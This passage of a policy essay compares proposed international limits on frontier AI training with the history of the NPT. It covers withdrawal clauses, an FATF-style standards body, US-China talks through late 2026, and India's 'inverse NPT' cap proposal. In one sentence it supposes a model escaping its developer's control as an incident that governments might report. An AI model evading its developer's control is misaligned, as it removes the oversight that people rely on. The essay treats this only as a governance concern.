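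Finke derives the four-month notice period from how fast companies can build data centres. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training, and an outsider that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. It then starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four. If a member gave four months' notice on the day the outsider began to build, it could resume large training runs as the outsider's facility opened. A twelve-month notice period could give the outsider an eight-month head start.

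Finke's short period thus protects a member that needs to leave. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, which protects the members that stay. They can ask for longer because they expect members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, whereas Finke assumes members have no reliable way to do this or to switch off one another's chips.

A short notice period would let an ambitious member leave as easily as a worried one. It would already have its data centres, so it could start training on the day its notice expired. Other governments would have only four months to agree on a response. After North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, the Security Council took three months merely to express concern. Finke defends the short period on the grounds that a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement. If no outsider had a realistic chance of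 catching up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. The four months would also have to change if construction became faster.

Finke's agreement would expire after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The parties would keep the bargaining power that states without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995, when they made the NPT permanent. But Finke acknowledges that companies that expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing for a race.

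Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop a state from leaving with what it has built, as North Korea did. The leaving state would have to remove its large clusters from its territory or destroy them under supervision, and Article XII would continue to apply to it. But a government that wants to build superintelligence needs those chips, so it would have a strong reason to refuse. If it did, enforcing the clause would depend on the same threat of force. Article XV also does not say whether a state may suspend its notice and resume it later, which was how North Korea justified leaving on one day's notice.

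The draft's notes suggest ways to make the penalty automatic. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing permission. Article XV requires neither, although Article VII lists remote switch-off as an option for the Council when it cannot verify how a member is using its chips. Such controls would work against a state that refused to hand anything over, while Pierre Goldschmidt's plan for permanent inspection after an NPT withdrawal would not. But a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

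### Standards and smaller agreements

Trager considers a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development very unlikely for now and proposes an arrangement that governments could set up within months, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries for fear of fines and of losing access to dollars. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

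An AI body could work the same way. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. The body could check whether a country had adopted the standards without sending anyone there, because laws are public. It could also collect data from the companies that supply computing power to leading developers. Members could refuse to buy AI services that depended on badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

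This avoids many of the disputes that have troubled nuclear inspection, but a state can have good laws that people do not obey. North Korea and Iran have both spent years on the Task Force's black list, so exclusion from trade has not persuaded the governments most willing to bear it to comply. The body also could not easily penalise the United States or China, because their companies supply most of the technology it would threaten to withhold. Trager expects both to join, especially if their trading partners do.

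The United States and China might still use the body to compete with each other. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that China is using international forums to spread rules that favour its companies and political aims, while the United States remains wary of such forums. They think Washington should take part so that others do not write the rules without it. If both governments took part for that reason, the standards would probably be weaker and take longer to agree, but they would bind more of the countries that matter.

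Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published narrower proposals for the United States and China in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

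These proposals do not require other countries to join, because they aim to stop Washington and Beijing from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. A hotline needs little enforcement, since both sides benefit from avoiding an accidental war, but inspectors would find it very hard to check whether a human had approved a cyberattack. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks between the two governments cannot be expected to produce even agreed red lines on cyber operations and military escalation.

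## 2024 to December 2026: which states might stay outside an AI agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union designed the NPT mainly to restrain other countries, and both kept their own arsenals. An agreement to limit frontier AI would first have to restrain the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. By December 2026 neither government had accepted any such limit. These two countries are therefore the first that might stay outside an agreement, ahead of India or any other country that might catch up later.

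### When rivals accept limits

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue, according to Hatz's summary, that agreement on the NPT came only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from joint restraint.

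The dates support this only in part. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, eleven years before the treaty opened for signature, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the danger plain to both sides. Yet the planned NATO fleet stalled the talks until late 1966. They moved once the two governments could settle the narrower matter of how to stop third countries from getting the bomb. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and Washington feared that China's test of 1964 would lead other countries to follow. Mutual vulnerability was not enough to produce a treaty, though it was probably necessary, since the plans of 1946 failed when only one side had the bomb.

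The superpowers first limited their own long-range forces in 1972, when they signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles, so a freeze did not leave it far behind. The Quincy Institute describes treaties like these as narrow in scope but strong on verification. They are a closer precedent for AI than the NPT because each side gave something up.

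After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States led China in AI by a year or more and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues put the lead nearer six months. A president who believes his country is well ahead will see a limit as helping its rival. Many American officials in 1946 were similarly confident that their nuclear monopoly would last.

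Even if AI rivals were evenly matched, that might not help them reach an agreement as it did with missiles. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), whose model Hatz reviews, find that a race for a new technology is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Both superpowers already had missiles by 1972, while AI developers are still competing for the system they expect to matter most.

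A danger shared by all these states could change their calculation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game that includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, but only if leaders believe in them. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, in a post quoted by the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

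### What governments have accepted so far

The clearest restriction dates from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The agreement required little of either government, because neither had wanted to hand that decision to AI and neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

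In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a recurring Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) describe in a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The panel assesses what AI can do and how risky it is, but does not judge governments' behavior. In September 2025 more than 200 experts, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for advanced AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any binding red lines.

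American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Biden was president. They held another dialogue in September 2026, under Trump, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments made the dialogue regular and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Their published accounts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House gave no starting date for the channel and, as the Greek outlet InfoCom points out, did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

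The hard part is deciding what to tell the other side. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A useful account of how a model escaped its developer's control could likewise reveal how the developer had built it. Trump told reporters after the summit that he was "not looking to open it up".

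He and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported that Xi had called more generally for AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government could also defend a good deal of automation by saying that the actions involved were not "major".

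Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, will sign a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", at their summit in November 2027. Britain takes over the group's presidency that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, lists his four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

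Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami this December. It would bring some expertise to any checking, since its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, by the Associated Press' figures. But the experts in Burnham's plan would examine companies, and he has not proposed inspecting governments.

| Step | Text | Duty | Means of checking |
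|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Leaders' statements | Humans decide on nuclear launches | None |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | No limit on AI development | Panel studies risks, not compliance |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two separate statements | To talk | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No published joint text on guardrails | Humans in military decisions, by Bessent's account | None |
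| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | Not yet written | Four aims | Outside experts would examine developers |

None of these steps addresses how large a model a company may train. The dispute over chips could also disrupt the new talks, since Washington tightened its export controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

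### India wants a say in the rules

India is the most likely holdout among countries not yet at the frontier. By October 2025 its government was offering developers 38,000 AI chips at 65 rupees an hour, about a quarter of the international price. Barnett estimates that this is roughly enough chips to train a frontier model, though India has spread them among many users. India is further behind in funding. Waslekar and colleagues expect it to have about $20 billion for AI and related research over the next few years, compared with perhaps $1 trillion in the United States.

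Indian officials worry that others will use technology, and the rules for it, to make the present ranking of countries permanent. Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, writes that India used to complain of being excluded from the talks where others wrote the rules, and now finds no talks to join. India would like a grand bargain between the United States and China even less, and Xavier calls that its "worst nightmare".

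Prime Minister Narendra Modi nonetheless called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. He asked for human oversight, safety built into the design, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that on the same trip he complained to the leaders of Brazil and South Africa that none of their three countries has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. He would have stronger grounds for a similar complaint under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, because its Executive Council would start with two members.

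Modi compared AI with nuclear power at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. Indians draw different lessons from the comparison. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told Waslekar and colleagues that the nuclear threat is still there, "But we are still there, too!" Other researchers they interviewed cared more about biased data, fraud and unequal access than about superintelligence, and one said that existential risk "will never be central to India's discourse".

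The government is somewhat less relaxed. Its November 2025 guidelines list loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI. Waslekar and his co-authors stress biological weapons, since terrorists who could make a pathogen with AI's help would no longer need to smuggle people and material across India's border. India would probably find it easier to support rules against that use of AI than a halt meant mainly to prevent superintelligence.

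### A treaty turned round

In *India's AI Gambit*, an essay also published by the Indian research centre NatStrat, Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, had already proposed terms that India might offer. He suggests a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP on training a model and 10²¹ on inference (running one). The cap would last ten years at first, with a review every five. An international laboratory would give all countries access to advanced research, and India, Brazil and South Africa would host training centres. India would assemble a core group with those two countries, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and then approach Washington and Beijing. This is advice to the Indian government, which has not adopted it.

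Waslekar calls the scheme an inverse NPT because the cap would stop only the first developers to reach it, most likely a few American and Chinese companies. He estimates that the cap is 100,000 times the compute used for India's current language models, which implies that those models took about 10²³ FLOP.

If the largest training runs now use 10²⁶ FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach the cap in log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9, years. India's models, growing at the same pace from 10²³ FLOP, would take a little over seven. India could therefore match the largest runs in compute within the ten years, if it could pay for the chips and find someone willing to sell them.

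Such a generous cap is a weak limit. It is 10,000 times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose, and it would not constrain leading companies for almost three years. Companies would also keep getting more from each FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the cap in the tenth year would achieve what would take about 59,000 times as much compute today. The inference cap needs more work because Waslekar does not define what it covers. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach the limit of 10²¹ in twelve days, so the cap cannot sensibly apply to everything a company runs. If it applied to each task, developers could divide large tasks into smaller ones.

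India would see the stricter draft quite differently because, on Waslekar's figures, it would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to repeat what it has already done.

A low limit that takes effect now preserves the lead of those who already have large models, and the countries behind them will resent it. A high limit gives those countries time to catch up, which the leaders will resent. Trump made this second complaint in September when he said that China wanted "to stop our progress because we're leading". The NPT's drafters preserved the lead of the states that had nuclear weapons, and in return offered other countries reactors and, in some cases, protection. Hatz reports a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Waslekar's version has the opposite weakness, since the two governments that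 would have to accept it have the most to lose.

He thinks both governments may be more receptive than people expect, because they do not want a few corporations to become too powerful. That is possible, but a government can restrain its own companies without a treaty that helps India.

India also has more to lose by refusing than it did in 1968. It buys its advanced chips abroad and has joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. It also has customers, engineers and data that foreign AI companies want. Xavier finds India sceptical of UN negotiations, where it has at times sided with China and Russia, but comfortable in small groups it helped to found, such as the International Solar Alliance. He expects it to create similar groups for AI. India may therefore end up with its own arrangement alongside an American and Chinese one, which would be milder than outright refusal.

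### Other governments, and the companies

The positions of other possible holdouts are less clear. One indication is a November 2023 vote in a UN General Assembly committee on whether to ask the Secretary-General for a report about autonomous weapons. The committee approved the request with 164 states in favour, but Russia and India were among the five that voted against it, and China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the eight that abstained. Although the vote concerned weapons rather than the training of frontier models, and some of these states preferred to discuss the subject in another forum, a government that objects to a report is unlikely to accept inspectors.

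Russia has the least to lose by staying out of an AI agreement, because the United States and its allies already deny it advanced chips. President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three issued a declaration on global security. But EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology.

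Waslekar and colleagues estimate that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates will each invest $50 billion to $60 billion in AI between 2025 and 2030, much of it with American partners. Both need American chips, so Washington could press them to join an agreement, as it pressed South Korea over the French plutonium plant. The Emirates have also proposed ways to govern extreme risks.

Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, which suggests that it accepts some rules. But the convention does not cover national defence, and given Israel's history with Dimona, inspections of military data centres would probably be the main obstacle to its joining an AI agreement.

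France already applies the European Union's AI Act. France and India chaired a summit in Paris in February 2025 at which about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain is now leading the call for a compact, which shows how quickly such positions can change. France would be more likely to object to terms others had settled without it, as it did in the 1960s.

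Companies cannot join a treaty, but they can make it easier or harder for their governments to do so. The leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development in a November 2026 essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On the other side, Waslekar and colleagues name the investor Peter Thiel among Trump's supporters in the technology industry who want no constraints on AI. No company has yet had to give up a large training run to obey an international limit, so nobody knows how firm the support for one is.

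### Two governments or twenty

The argument for starting small is that very few governments matter at first. If the United States and China agreed, they and the chip-making countries could slow everyone else for a time, and two delegations can settle a text faster than a hundred. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham has pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 formed small working groups to draft principles that each country then applied. The nuclear suppliers also began with seven governments meeting in private. In Verdier's model, the most reluctant state worsens the terms of a single treaty for everybody, which is another reason to start small.

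Those who want broad membership from the start reply that countries outside a club see its rules as a cartel's. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager warn that arrangements run by technologically advanced states could deepen the division between rich and poor countries. Hatz notes that people also make this criticism of the nuclear regime. France and China had no part in drafting the NPT and stayed out until 1992. Outsiders may also become more dangerous as the compute needed for a given ability falls, so an agreement that plans to add them later has less time to do so than the NPT had.

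India's history complicates that reply. India sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty and argued its case for years, but still refused to sign because the terms did not suit it. Broad forums also have problems, such as the G20's reliance on consensus, which lets one government hold up a text, as single delegations have done at the NPT's review conferences.

The case for starting with the United States and China is stronger for limits on training, because those limits would achieve nothing without them. But the two should leave some terms open, above all the level of the cap and who may change it, until India and the other likely builders have negotiated them. Other countries have little reason to wait for the two on incident reports and outside testing, because a country gains from those rules even if others refuse them. Burnham's G20 would also bring in most of the governments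 discussed here, though not Israel, the Emirates or Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips.
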